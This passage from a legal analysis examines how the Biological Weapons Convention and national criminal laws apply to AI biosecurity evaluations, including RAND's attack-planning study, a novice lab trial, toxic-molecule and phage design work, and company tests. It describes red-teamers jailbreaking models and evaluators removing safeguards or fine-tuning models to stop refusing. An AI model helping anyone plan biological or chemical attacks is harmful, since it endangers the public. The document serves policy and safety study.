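Project Jefferson copied a pathogen that already existed. Creating one that nobody is known to possess is harder to justify, and Enemark considers it a presumptive breach of Article I because defending against an imaginary threat is a weak justification. Officials reply that studying a threat before an enemy acts shortens the time between discovering it and having a drug or vaccine for it. Tucker doubts that such studies predict much, because analysts tend to assume that an adversary would solve a problem as they would. Leitenberg quotes a common defence of the practice,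 that testing a bulletproof vest requires a bullet, and replies that bullets already exist and are not prohibited.

Other governments said little about the three projects. Germany and Australia defended the American programme in Geneva, while Iran and China criticised it mildly. Some European officials worried in private that it would be "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate defence. In 2002 the head of India's military laboratories said that India had tested some agents in small amounts to prepare safeguards, and that no convention prevented this. These few statements do not amount to an agreed interpretation, and the other governments' silence is poor evidence that they accepted the American one.

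### When measuring a capability becomes developing it

Threat assessment includes "red teaming", in which defenders play the attacker. Tucker notes that this ranges from written scenarios and computer models to making new pathogens in a laboratory. Most AI testing is closer to the written scenarios than to the laboratory work. The closest precedent in the legal literature is a set of computer simulations of a smallpox attack on a city, run by scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Enemark states that such modelling does not violate international law, even though one of the scientists said that it would be "a terrorist recipe" in the wrong hands.

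A simulation can therefore be dangerous and lawful, but four cases show that this does not excuse every kind of test.

A physical bomblet raises the clearest problem because it may be prohibited as soon as someone builds it. Critics read the convention as making no exception for bomblets built for defensive purposes.

A government that commissions a computer design for a weapon it wants has begun to develop that weapon, even though no object exists yet, because design normally comes before production. If researchers ask an AI tool for a design only to score the answer, and nobody means to build the result, the work is not directed towards a weapon. A peaceful purpose can justify work on an agent, but perhaps not on a delivery device. If researchers asked a model to design a sprayer for pathogens and then built a prototype to check the answer, they would raise the same problem as Clear Vision.

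An attack plan that a model writes in a test resembles the scenarios that red teams have long written. The evaluator wants to know whether the model can produce a competent plan, and has no use for the plan once experts have graded it. The test is therefore measurement rather than development, even if the plan is very good. It would be different if the evaluator's office also held a pathogen and kept improving the plan until it worked.

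The hardest case is a model tuned to be dangerous. Evaluators may train a model to stop refusing requests, or give it extra specialist knowledge, to find out how much it could help a determined attacker. As with the bomblet, they create the capability they fear, and it still exists after the study. Someone who gives great weight to the preamble could call this development. The difficulty is again that the ban requires a prohibited object, and on the better reading such a model is neither an agent nor equipment unless it is designed to release or deliver a pathogen. Tuning it becomes development when it serves a project to make an agent or a device.

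### Which factors count

Some of the factors that people use to draw this line come from the treaty. One is physical output, because Article I prohibits only agents, toxins and equipment. Another is scale, because the agents clause includes a quantity test. That test does not apply directly to files, but by analogy, an evaluation that needs fifty sample answers does not explain a polished catalogue of thousands, and the surplus would be evidence of another purpose.

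A link to defence also has a basis in the Convention's text, through the words "prophylactic" and "protective". According to Goldblat, the negotiators understood "prophylactic" to mean medical work such as diagnosis and immunisation, and "protective" to mean equipment such as masks, filters and detectors. They ruled out keeping agents for defence, retaliation or deterrence. Goldblat's examples do not include safeguards for AI models. A study that informs such safeguards fits more easily under "other peaceful purposes", which Goldblat assumes to include scientific experiments. The link to defence must also be real, because the exception would have no limit if every test of an offensive capability counted as defensive just because its results might help someone.

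Article I does not require states to open sensitive research to outside scrutiny, as the British paper of 1968 proposed, so secrecy alone does not make defensive work unlawful. People with long experience of the British, American, Swedish and Russian biodefence programmes told Leitenberg that transparency was the key to removing doubts about a programme. Secrecy is therefore evidence about a programme's purpose, but it is ambiguous in AI research, where a tester may hide a method to prevent misuse. Tucker's proposal for biodefence would suit such cases. Governments would disclose the existence of every project, including classified ones, but omit the technical details that could help an attacker.

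Several sharper lines are only proposals. One, which Leitenberg finds plausible, is that research becomes development when someone experiments with combining an agent and a munition or dispersal device, even if the experiment uses a harmless substitute. Clear Vision would count as development under this proposal, but a purely digital study would not. But a state could create a new pathogen without crossing this line. Tucker wants governments to renounce creating more harmful pathogens for threat assessment, with rare exceptions for testing drugs and vaccines against those that other countries have already made. Tucker also wants several agencies to review each project, because an agency's own lawyers may feel pressure to find loopholes. Leitenberg would keep intelligence services out of biodefence altogether. These precautions are sensible, but ignoring them does not by itself breach Article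 I.

The fine-tuned model in the example project is lawful under all the factors that come from the treaty. The researchers are using it for a scientific comparison and have no plan to turn its answers into an agent or a device. They have not announced the model, but that is weak grounds for suspicion, especially since they intend to release the results. If they tuned it further to remove its refusals, they would need a better explanation of the test's purpose, though they would still not be developing a weapon. If they began using the model to improve a particular pathogen and had the results made in a laboratory, they would have to justify the agent itself, and wanting to see whether the model was right might not be a sufficient justification.

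## Studies of AI assistance tested against Article I

Most studies of AI assistance with biology produce only text, which Article I barely covers. A few produce cells, DNA or viruses, which someone must be able to justify. What the researchers physically made and why they made it therefore matter more than how alarming the study sounds.

### Attack plans on paper

RAND, a US research institute, ran one of the best-known early studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult, and planned biological attacks across four scenarios. In each, one team could use only the internet, while two could also use a language model from the summer of 2023. Each member could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, then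 graded the plans' feasibility on a nine-point scale.

Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average and plans written without one scored 3.52, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.64). No plan in either group was detailed and accurate enough to support an effective attack. An extra team of people skilled at getting past models' safeguards wrote the highest-scoring plan, but Mouton and colleagues attribute the quality of its biology to diligent reading of published papers.

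The main comparison was between a group of eight plans and a group of four, so it could have missed a real effect. One of the two models also refused many detailed questions, so the study partly measured that model's safeguards. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should treat the findings as conclusive. They are also out of date, because AI companies have replaced the models of 2023 many times.

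Article I is easy to apply here because the teams made nothing except documents, and they wrote those for graders.

AI developers still run exercises of this type. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which participants planned how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some had help from an unreleased version of the company's Beam model and others from Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Graders looked for 14 elements that a workable laboratory protocol should contain. Beam appeared slightly less helpful than Kimi K3, though the difference was not statistically significant. Reflection was testing whether releasing Beam would add to the help people could already get elsewhere, a narrower question than RAND's.

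A protocol for making a virus is closer to production than a plan for releasing one, so this trial needs slightly more careful legal analysis than RAND's. But the participants had no access to a laboratory, and nobody tested their protocols. The researchers used the protocols to compare two models, so the exercise was measurement rather than development.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hands-on study that a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran in the summer of 2025. The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attended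 up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no technical instruction.

The five tasks together modelled the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with them succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those without, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a language model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are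 consistent with either a slight hindrance or a considerable benefit.

Participants in this trial grew a standard line of human cells, assembled loops of DNA and produced particles of an adeno-associated virus carrying a gene for a green fluorescent protein. Adeno-associated viruses are not known to cause disease, and doctors use engineered versions to deliver gene therapy.

Article I therefore applies to the trial, and the organisers needed a peaceful justification for the virus. Their justification was good because the virus is a common research tool, the samples were the size needed for laboratory measurements, and the purpose was to find out whether AI helps beginners. The organisers had also registered the trial in advance and obtained approval from an ethics board. The Convention requires neither step, but both left a dated record of the study's purpose.

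Article I bans agents and equipment, and the skills practised in this trial are neither. University practical courses teach much the same techniques every year. A critic could still object that the organisers chose these tasks because the same skills could help someone make a weapon, so the trial amounted to a rehearsal for production. A rehearsal would count as development if it served a project to make a prohibited agent, but this trial served no such project. The organisers also split the work into separate tasks, so participants did not run the steps as one continuous process. This made the trial less realistic, but also less like a production run.

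### Toxic molecules in a file

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues took an AI drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and changed it to favour them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports that within hours the model had listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules, some of them known chemical agents and others new. The researchers made none of the molecules. The exercise had no participants or comparison group because it was a demonstration of how easily someone could misuse such a tool.

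This case falls mainly under the Chemical Weapons Convention, not the BWC, because an invented nerve agent is a synthetic chemical and not a toxin. Both treaties would apply only if the list included a toxin and someone made it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans development, but unlike the BWC, it names research among the purposes for which people may lawfully have toxic chemicals, provided that the types and quantities fit the purpose. A list of structures is not a chemical, so the researchers did not need this exemption, but they would have if they had made a few of the molecules to check the predictions. The treaty also places special limits on certain listed chemicals, including some nerve agents, and a laboratory that made one would have to comply with them.

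The model is a harder legal case than the list, but it falls outside the equipment clauses of both the BWC and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics of the CIA's Clear Vision bomblet argued that engineering counts and the owner's intent does not. By that reasoning, software set to seek out toxicity looks designed for harm, even when its users wanted to give a warning. But the BWC clause covers things designed to *use* an agent or toxin, and this model only proposed molecules. The Chemical Weapons Convention clause covers only equipment specifically designed for use directly in connection with employing chemical munitions or devices.

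One prohibition in the chemical treaty could apply to purely digital work. It forbids states to engage in "any military preparations to use chemical weapons". A defence ministry that used the same software to choose a poison for its arsenal might breach that rule before anyone had made the poison. The BWC has no equivalent wording, so the same conduct with a biological agent would breach the treaty only if it counted as development.

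### Working viruses from a genome model

In 2025 researchers used two biological design tools, Evo and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Both tools are genome language models, trained on DNA sequences much as a chatbot is trained on text. The researchers based the designs on a small, well-studied phage, had the DNA made and tested whether it produced working viruses. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of the designs did, and that their sequences differed substantially from known ones. The experiment showed that the tools could contribute to a working virus, but it did not measure how much they helped, because it had no comparison group of people working without AI.

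This case is the hardest of the four because the researchers created biological agents that had not existed before. The 2011 understanding of Article I includes artificial agents, so the researchers could not have argued that a computer-written virus falls outside the treaty. But the same understanding refers to agents that affect humans, animals or plants, and phages infect bacteria. A government could therefore argue that Article I does not cover phages, although the treaty's text contains no such limit.

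The phage experiment would easily satisfy the agents clause whatever the answer. Scientists have studied phages for decades, doctors have used some to treat bacterial infections, and testing whether a design works takes only a small amount of material.

Using the same method on a virus that infects people would be much harder to justify. Enemark's presumption against creating a pathogen that nobody is known to possess would apply, because that is what a design tool produces. The researchers would have to explain why they needed that type of agent, and curiosity about the tool would be a weak explanation. When Chan and colleagues wrote their review, no published study had taken a new human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation. They also point out that a novel sequence is not necessarily dangerous, because a virus needs several other traits to cause widespread harm.

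Some work falls between these two cases. In one project that the review describes, researchers used a protein design model to make more stable versions of an H5N1 bird flu surface protein, then tested them in the laboratory. The protein is a component of a dangerous virus, so under the 2011 understanding its makers need a peaceful justification. Vaccine research provides one, since a stable surface protein is useful in a vaccine and cannot cause an infection by itself.

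Evo 2 also shows how far computer-only work can go before Article I applies. Its developers left viruses known to infect humans out of the training data. Other researchers later trained the model further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to predict how one of them might escape immunity. The resulting model is more worrying, but on the better reading of the treaty, the researchers produced neither an agent nor equipment.

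### What current models can do

All of these studies used models that newer ones have since surpassed. The most detailed recent evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a safety report issued with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It describes this as a cautious assumption, because nobody can be fully confident whether the model has reached that level. It also judges that the model cannot replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

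That judgment rests on several kinds of tests, all done on paper or on a computer. Outside and in-house experts worked through weapons scenarios with a version of the model that had its safeguards removed. The biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert gave it the top score, which represents the insight of a world-leading specialist. Reviewers found errors of scale and figures that were guesses, which people without the relevant expertise often missed.

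In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams with plant disease specialists did slightly better on average than the three without, but the best of those three beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. A real version of the pathogen would need a justification under Article I, but the exercise used no pathogen and had a protective purpose.

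Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows to design a new or enhanced agent capable of mass harm. Experts rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. This exercise comes closest of all to the wording of the ban on development, because people deliberately tried to design something prohibited. Like RAND's study, it stays outside the ban because the fellows wanted to learn what the model could contribute and no one meant to make the agent. A company would be prudent to record that purpose in writing before such an exercise begins.

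The company's newest model is only modestly stronger. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November system card on a written exercise about bacteriophages. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without Claude Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. However, no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model cannot yet substitute for rare experts, but complains that the company has not explained what result would change its mind.

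These ratings are uncertain. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called its finding on new weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to involve more people in its tests and commission independent risk assessments. Some outside testing already happens. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge tests, this OpenAI model beat every model the biosecurity group had tested before. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

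Companies have also reported worrying use outside their tests. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) counts five cases. A company can block an account because its user could be supporting a weapon, but that possibility is not enough under Article I, because much research that could support a weapon also has a peaceful justification.

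### Whether hands-on skill is still a barrier

Sceptics think reports like these overstate the danger, since making a biological agent takes practical skill that people acquire slowly and often cannot put into words. Their best evidence is the laboratory trial, in which about 95 per cent of the people using AI failed to complete the central tasks, even with eight weeks, a stocked laboratory and models that would answer freely. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of that group would succeed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what careful handling looks like. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use.

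The sceptics also have some historical evidence. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of almost 210,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Only 36 of them used a biological weapon, and the median death toll in those 36 was zero. Most of that record predates capable language models, so it is better evidence of how hard biological attacks used to be than of how hard they are now.

The first evidence against the sceptics comes from the same trial. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices managed it with the internet alone. So few people finished the whole sequence that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with language models also got further in almost every part of the work, even when they did not finish. The trial tested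 models from mid-2025, and the people using them had four hours of training.

The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone, across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. They also cite an analysis that argues people exaggerate the barrier of hands-on skill, and that found current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. This finding weakens the sceptics' case but does not refute it, because a novice with accurate guidance could still fail at the bench.

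Automation could matter more than better instructions. The review describes a robotic system, run by AI agents, that grew and maintained cells about as well as people do by hand. If a machine does the pipetting, the user no longer needs that manual skill, but still needs access to the machine and enough understanding to notice when a run has failed.

Lack of hands-on skill still seems to hold back untrained people working alone, but the trial can no longer show by how much. It is a weaker obstacle for a group that includes a trained biologist, and weaker still for a state. This difference matters because the Convention's prohibitions bind states. A government laboratory already employs skilled experimentalists, so its potential gains from a model are speed and help outside its specialists' fields. Studies of novices provide little evidence about either benefit.

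### The price of staying harmless

Researchers can keep a study outside Article I's prohibitions by using harmless organisms, asking written questions or working only on a computer. These choices have different legal effects, and each makes the result less informative.

A study that uses a harmless organism still falls under the agents clause, but the choice of organism makes it easy to justify. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* refers to "harmless proxy tasks" for this kind of research. A harmless organism does not help under the equipment clause. Critics of Clear Vision objected to the bomblet itself, so using harmless bacteria in it did not resolve their objection. Nor does a substitute protect a state that is practising for weapons work, since a weapons programme also has good reason to train with something safe.

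This approach leaves the meaning of the result uncertain, and the error can go in either direction. The organisers of the laboratory trial supplied the materials and simplified some of the DNA work, which made the tasks easier than a real project. They also barred participants from asking anyone for help, though an attacker could do so. A harmless virus may be easier or harder to produce than a dangerous one.

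A good substitute also makes the dangerous agent harder to justify. If researchers can answer the question with a harmless virus, a laboratory that uses a pathogen has to explain what the pathogen adds. The justification for one type of agent is weak when another type would do, although Article I does not require researchers always to choose the safest organism. A laboratory that already holds a pathogen for vaccine research could make a better case, but only for work connected with that research or some other peaceful need.

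Written tests raise no issue under the agents clause, but their scores reveal little about practical skill. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, while human experts averaged 22 per cent. This does not show that the model would be better than they are at laboratory work. Companies act on such results anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for an older product, explains that the company applied its stricter biological safeguards without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that a lawyer could not rely on a company's risk category as a finding of fact in an argument about Article I.

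Written tests can also contain more dangerous information than laboratory trials because they are legally simpler. Researchers can ask a model about a pathogen that no one would give to a novice to measure uplift, and have experts write down the correct answer.

Computer-only studies don't show whether a design would function. Anthropic plans to retire one of its automated tests of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would be biologically viable. Researchers could check phage designs safely and lawfully by making them, but if they made a dangerous virus, they would have to justify producing a physical agent by their wish to validate a test. A better course is to validate the scoring method on harmless designs and accept some doubt about the rest.

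### The trial and the written test in the example project

The university team's laboratory trial resembles the one in Massachusetts, and the same peaceful purpose justifies its participants' handling of a harmless virus. The government's help in funding the study does not change this, although it would make it harder for the state to deny responsibility for the work if any of it were unlawful.

The trial's outcome does not affect its legality. It would be worrying if the participants with the model did far better, but that would not change whether Article I prohibits the virus. Article I also covers retention, so the team should know why it is keeping any leftover virus. Wanting to repeat the experiment is a sufficient reason to keep a harmless strain.

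The questions in the written test are only text, even though the same team keeps a virus nearby. The test is not development under Article I either, because the researchers want a score and have no project that could use the answers. Article I would allow this part of the study even if every question concerned a known weapons agent.

Pressure to make the trial more realistic could bring the two parts closer together. A reviewer might say that success with a harmless virus proves little and suggest a weakened strain of one of the pathogens in the written test. Such strains have peaceful uses, including in vaccines, so the team might well be able to justify using one. But it would need a separate justification, explaining why the weakened strain would answer a question that the harmless virus could not, and how much of it the participants needed.

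## How the Convention binds individual researchers and companies

The Convention binds only states, so it applies to researchers only through the national laws that Article IV requires. Under that article, each State Party must take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the activities banned in Article I (treaty text hosted by NTI). This duty applies within the state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "under its control anywhere", so a government must also regulate a laboratory it runs abroad.

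### What Article IV demands of a government

A government prohibits biological weapons by passing a law, but it also needs inspectors, police and laboratory security to prevent anyone from making them. Article IV lets each state choose its measures and sets no penalties.

A state does not necessarily breach Article IV when somebody on its territory makes a biological weapon. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to do what it reasonably can, not to succeed. The same reading makes sense for Article IV, since no government can watch every laboratory, but no court has ruled on whether it applies.

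Article IV covers the five activities in Article I but not transfer or assistance, which Article III prohibits for states. A government that only copied Article IV into its criminal code might be unable to punish a citizen who helped a foreign weapons programme.

The States Parties have agreed on some of what Article IV involves. In 2011 the Seventh Review Conference called on them to adopt "penal legislation" and to secure agents and toxins in laboratories and in transit. It also asked them to apply their laws to their nationals, including companies, anywhere in the world, if their constitutions and international law allow it.

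The conference only recommended training, voluntary codes of conduct and efforts to make people in the biological sciences aware of the treaty and of national law. A state therefore does not breach the treaty by lacking a code of conduct, though it would struggle to show that it had taken the necessary measures if it had no criminal law on biological weapons. The reference to the biological sciences could leave out a software engineer who writes questions about pathogens for a language model. Another passage refers to "relevant professionals in the private and public sectors", so governments could extend this training to AI companies without a new agreement.

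### Resolution 1540

Article IV binds only States Parties. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* imposes a similar duty on all states, and is binding because the Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. States must adopt and enforce laws that forbid any "non-State actor" to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use biological weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing, which Article IV does not mention.

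The resolution defines a "non-State actor" as anyone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. That includes AI companies and professors at private universities as well as terrorists.

The resolution does not make AI research an offence. It does not define "biological weapons", but it rules out any interpretation that conflicts with states' rights and obligations under the BWC, so Article I remains the natural test for what counts as one. The resolution also requires controls on "related materials", which include some technology, and many states apply these controls through export licences.

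Implementation of Resolution 1540 is uneven. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026) reports that 157 states had named a contact point for the resolution by March 2026, but a state can name a responsible official without having a working law. Several Security Council members pointed to persistent differences in states' capacity. A comprehensive review is due in 2027.

### Three criminal laws compared

The main American offence is in section 175 of the federal criminal code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022). Britain has the *Biological Weapons Act 1974*. Germany's War Weapons Control Act, the *Kriegswaffenkontrollgesetz* (1961), covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, with the biological offences in section 20.

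| Provision | Banned act | Mental element | Room for research | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, section 175(a) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring, acquiring, retaining or possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or assisting a foreign state or any organisation to do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | "Bona fide research" is not use as a weapon | Up to life |
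| US, section 175(b) | Possessing an agent, toxin or delivery system of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified | Knowledge | "Bona fide research" can justify possession | Up to 10 years |
| Britain, section 1(1) | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining an unjustified agent or toxin, or equipment designed for hostile use | None stated | Not mentioned; research must count as a peaceful purpose | Up to life |
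| Britain, section 1(1A) | Transferring an agent or toxin that is likely to be kept or used for other than peaceful purposes, or arranging its transfer | Knowledge or reason to believe | Not mentioned; research must count as a peaceful purpose | Up to life |
| Germany, section 20 | Developing or producing biological weapons, or inducing or encouraging someone else to do so | Intent, or recklessness for inducing and encouraging | The definition of a weapon excludes things that serve scientific research | Normally 2 to 15 years |

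Congress added the words "bona fide research" to section 175 in October 2001, in the same amendment that created the offence of unjustified possession. Neither the treaty nor the British Act contains the phrase. The amendment omitted a comma, so one passage read "protective bona fide research", which a strict reader could have limited to research for protection. Congress inserted the comma in June 2002. The original Act of 1990 came with a statement that Congress did not intend it to restrict "peaceful scientific research or development".

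Section 175(b) makes the lack of a reasonable justification part of the definition of the crime, although the US Congressional Research Service described the research wording as an exemption in 2004. On an ordinary reading, the prosecution therefore has to prove that the justification was missing, which protects a researcher better than a defence the accused has to establish. The words "bona fide" still allow a jury to find that the research was a pretext.

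Section 1(1) of Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 follows Article I closely and does not mention a state of mind. English courts generally presume that a serious offence requires a guilty mind unless Parliament has clearly excluded it, so a technician who did not know what was in a vial would probably not be guilty. A British researcher has to argue that the work has a peaceful purpose, which is usually easy for ordinary experiments.

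Germany exempts research by narrowing the definition of a weapon. The English translation of its *War Weapons List* (1998), an annex to the Act, excludes equipment, substances and organisms used for civilian purposes or for "scientific, medical and industrial research". The current German text keeps this exclusion.

### Where the national laws depart from the treaty

The American and German laws are more permissive than the treaty about equipment. Article I's ban on equipment has no exception for peaceful purposes, a point critics raised about the CIA's Clear Vision bomblet. Section 175 extends the peaceful-purposes exception to delivery systems, and the German exclusion covers equipment too. An American contractor could therefore have a good defense to a criminal charge over a device that put the United States in breach of the Convention. The British Act keeps the treaty's structure, so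 a British contractor would face the same argument in court that governments face under the treaty.

National definitions of an agent can also be wider than the agreed readings of Article I. American law, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), covers microorganisms and their components that can cause disease or malfunction in people, animals, plants "or another living organism". A virus that attacks bacteria seems to fit this definition, although the 2011 understanding of Article I mentions only humans, animals and plants. The American definition also covers organisms that damage "material of any kind", which Borkar and colleagues want the treaty to cover. The German list includes genetic elements linked to listed organisms' ability to cause disease, as well as harmful insects, which Denmark and the Netherlands thought the Convention did not cover.

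Austria's criminal code, the Strafgesetzbuch, provides one way to separate research from development. It punishes anyone who develops a biological agent "for the purpose of production" if the agent is both intended and suitable for mass destruction. That wording does not cover an Austrian scientist who studies a dangerous mechanism with no plan to produce anything. Other countries may draw the line elsewhere, and Austria's wording does not settle what "develop" means in the Convention.

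A separate American provision, section 175b, makes it a crime to possess certain listed agents without the required registration, even for a good purpose such as vaccine research. The penalty is up to five years in prison. Such rules depend on careful drafting. In 2018, VERTIC, a London group that helps governments write laws to implement treaties, published a note on an error in US biological weapons law that had led to criminal charges being dropped. VERTIC later reported that the error had been corrected.

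Companies can commit these offences too. In the American statute, "whoever" includes corporations. Under the British Act, a director or manager whose negligence leads to a company's offence is also guilty. The head of an AI company's laboratory could therefore face prosecution for failing to supervise work with biological agents. As a safeguard, prosecutions for the main offence in England and Wales require the Attorney General's consent, except in certain customs cases. German criminal law punishes only individuals, but the authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences.

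German law comes closest to covering advice. Encouraging someone else's weapons work is an offence, and providing know-how can count as encouragement. Switzerland has a similar rule in its *Federal Act of 13 December 1996 on War Material*, under which anyone who intentionally promotes the development of biological weapons faces up to ten years in prison. Because the Swiss rule requires intent, it protects an ordinary scientific author. Germany also punishes reckless encouragement, and recklessness is close to gross negligence, so an author there has more reason to document why a detailed publication was justified. The German offence still requires encouraging someone else's weapons work, and a general contribution to science does not obviously do that.

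Courts apply these laws to people working outside state programmes. According to Police Chief Magazine's *The Rising Threat of Bioterrorism*, a Düsseldorf court in 2020 sentenced a man to ten years in prison for preparing a serious act of violence and violating the War Weapons Control Act. He had made a toxin and was in contact with a member of Islamic State. This was an easy case, so it gives little guidance on when a court would find that a scientist had broken these laws.

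### Offences aimed at information

The three weapons laws mostly cover agents and equipment. AI researchers who hold only text face more legal risk from offences that cover information directly, and these offences work very differently in American and British law.

The American offence, section 842(p) of the federal criminal code, covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, including a biological weapon. The information need only relate to making or using the weapon "in whole or in part", so the provision could cover a fairly small technical detail. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

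The required state of mind limits the offence. Prosecutors must prove either that the distributor intended someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or that the distributor knew the recipient intended to do so. An author who merely suspects that an unknown reader might misuse a paper has neither the intent nor the knowledge required.

The US Constitution partly explains this narrow wording. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators first proposed a ban on bomb-making instructions after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, but it took three Congresses to pass one, partly because of concerns about free speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Brandenburg* decision, the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Later cases seemed to give the government more room to punish people who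 teach particular individuals how to commit a specific offence. That distinction favours someone who publishes a paper over someone who coaches one person in private.

Britain's offence requires much less. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* applies to anyone who collects, records or possesses information of a kind likely to help someone plan or carry out terrorism. Since 2019 it has also covered viewing such information online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to show that the accused supported terrorism or planned to share the material. In 2009 the House of Lords narrowed the offence by holding that the information must, by its nature, call for an explanation. This test excludes a train timetable, but it might still cover a detailed answer key about a weapons pathogen.

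A researcher's protection under section 58 depends on having a "reasonable excuse". Parliament amended the Act in 2019 to state that "academic research" and journalism are such excuses, as is having no reason to believe that the document contained information of this kind. Under another section of the Act, once the accused produces enough evidence to raise the excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

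The Act's academic excuse applies more clearly to university researchers than to employees of AI companies. Testing a commercial model before release is useful safety work, but it may not be "academic". The list of excuses is not exhaustive, so an employee could still argue that the testing was reasonable. That argument should usually succeed if the employer authorised the work and stored the results securely.

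Section 58 covers possession and viewing, while the Terrorism Act 2006 covers distribution. The University of Edinburgh's *counter terrorism and security* guidance describes an offence of disseminating terrorist publications to encourage others to engage in terrorism. The 2006 Act also covers distributing material that helps terrorists, and it can apply even if the distributor was only reckless about that effect. But such material counts as a terrorist publication only if at least some readers are likely to understand that it is meant wholly or mainly to be useful for terrorism. A scientific paper with a clear research question is unlikely to meet that test, but an answer key posted without context is harder to defend.

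### When a private study becomes the state's own act

If a study counts as the act of a state, Article I applies to it directly. Lawyers decide whether it does using the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission adopted in 2001. A ministry, army or government laboratory acts as the state. So does a body exercising governmental authority that the law has given it. A private group's conduct also counts as the state's if the group acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

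Funding alone usually does not make a researcher's conduct attributable to the state. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make all of the rebels' conduct attributable to the United States. An ordinary research grant gives a state far less control, since the scientists choose the question and the methods.

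A government AI institute that tests a model with its own staff is carrying out an act of the state. If it hires a company and specifies which test to run, the test is also attributable to the state, much as Battelle's bomblet was when the CIA commissioned it. If a company designs and runs a test on its own initiative and later sends the results to the institute, the test remains a private act. Cases between these are harder, such as when the institute supplies half the questions and approves the final design. A court would probably look at who directed the particular activity said to breach the treaty, rather than at the overall relationship between the institute and the company.

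A state remains responsible under the Convention for work that its domestic law authorises. The US Code bars certain people from possessing listed agents but exempts "any duly authorized United States governmental activity". That exemption can protect a person from prosecution, but a state cannot rely on its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty. A government therefore has good reason to have a lawyer check a commissioned test against Article I before the test starts, and to keep a written record of its purpose.

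If a study remains a private activity, the government still has duties under Article IV. It may be responsible for failing to prohibit or prevent a banned activity, although the researchers' conduct is not treated as its own.

### Legal protection for people who test models

The American, British and German provisions discussed here have no special rule for people who test AI models. Testers rely on the general exceptions for research and peaceful purposes, or on lacking the required intent.

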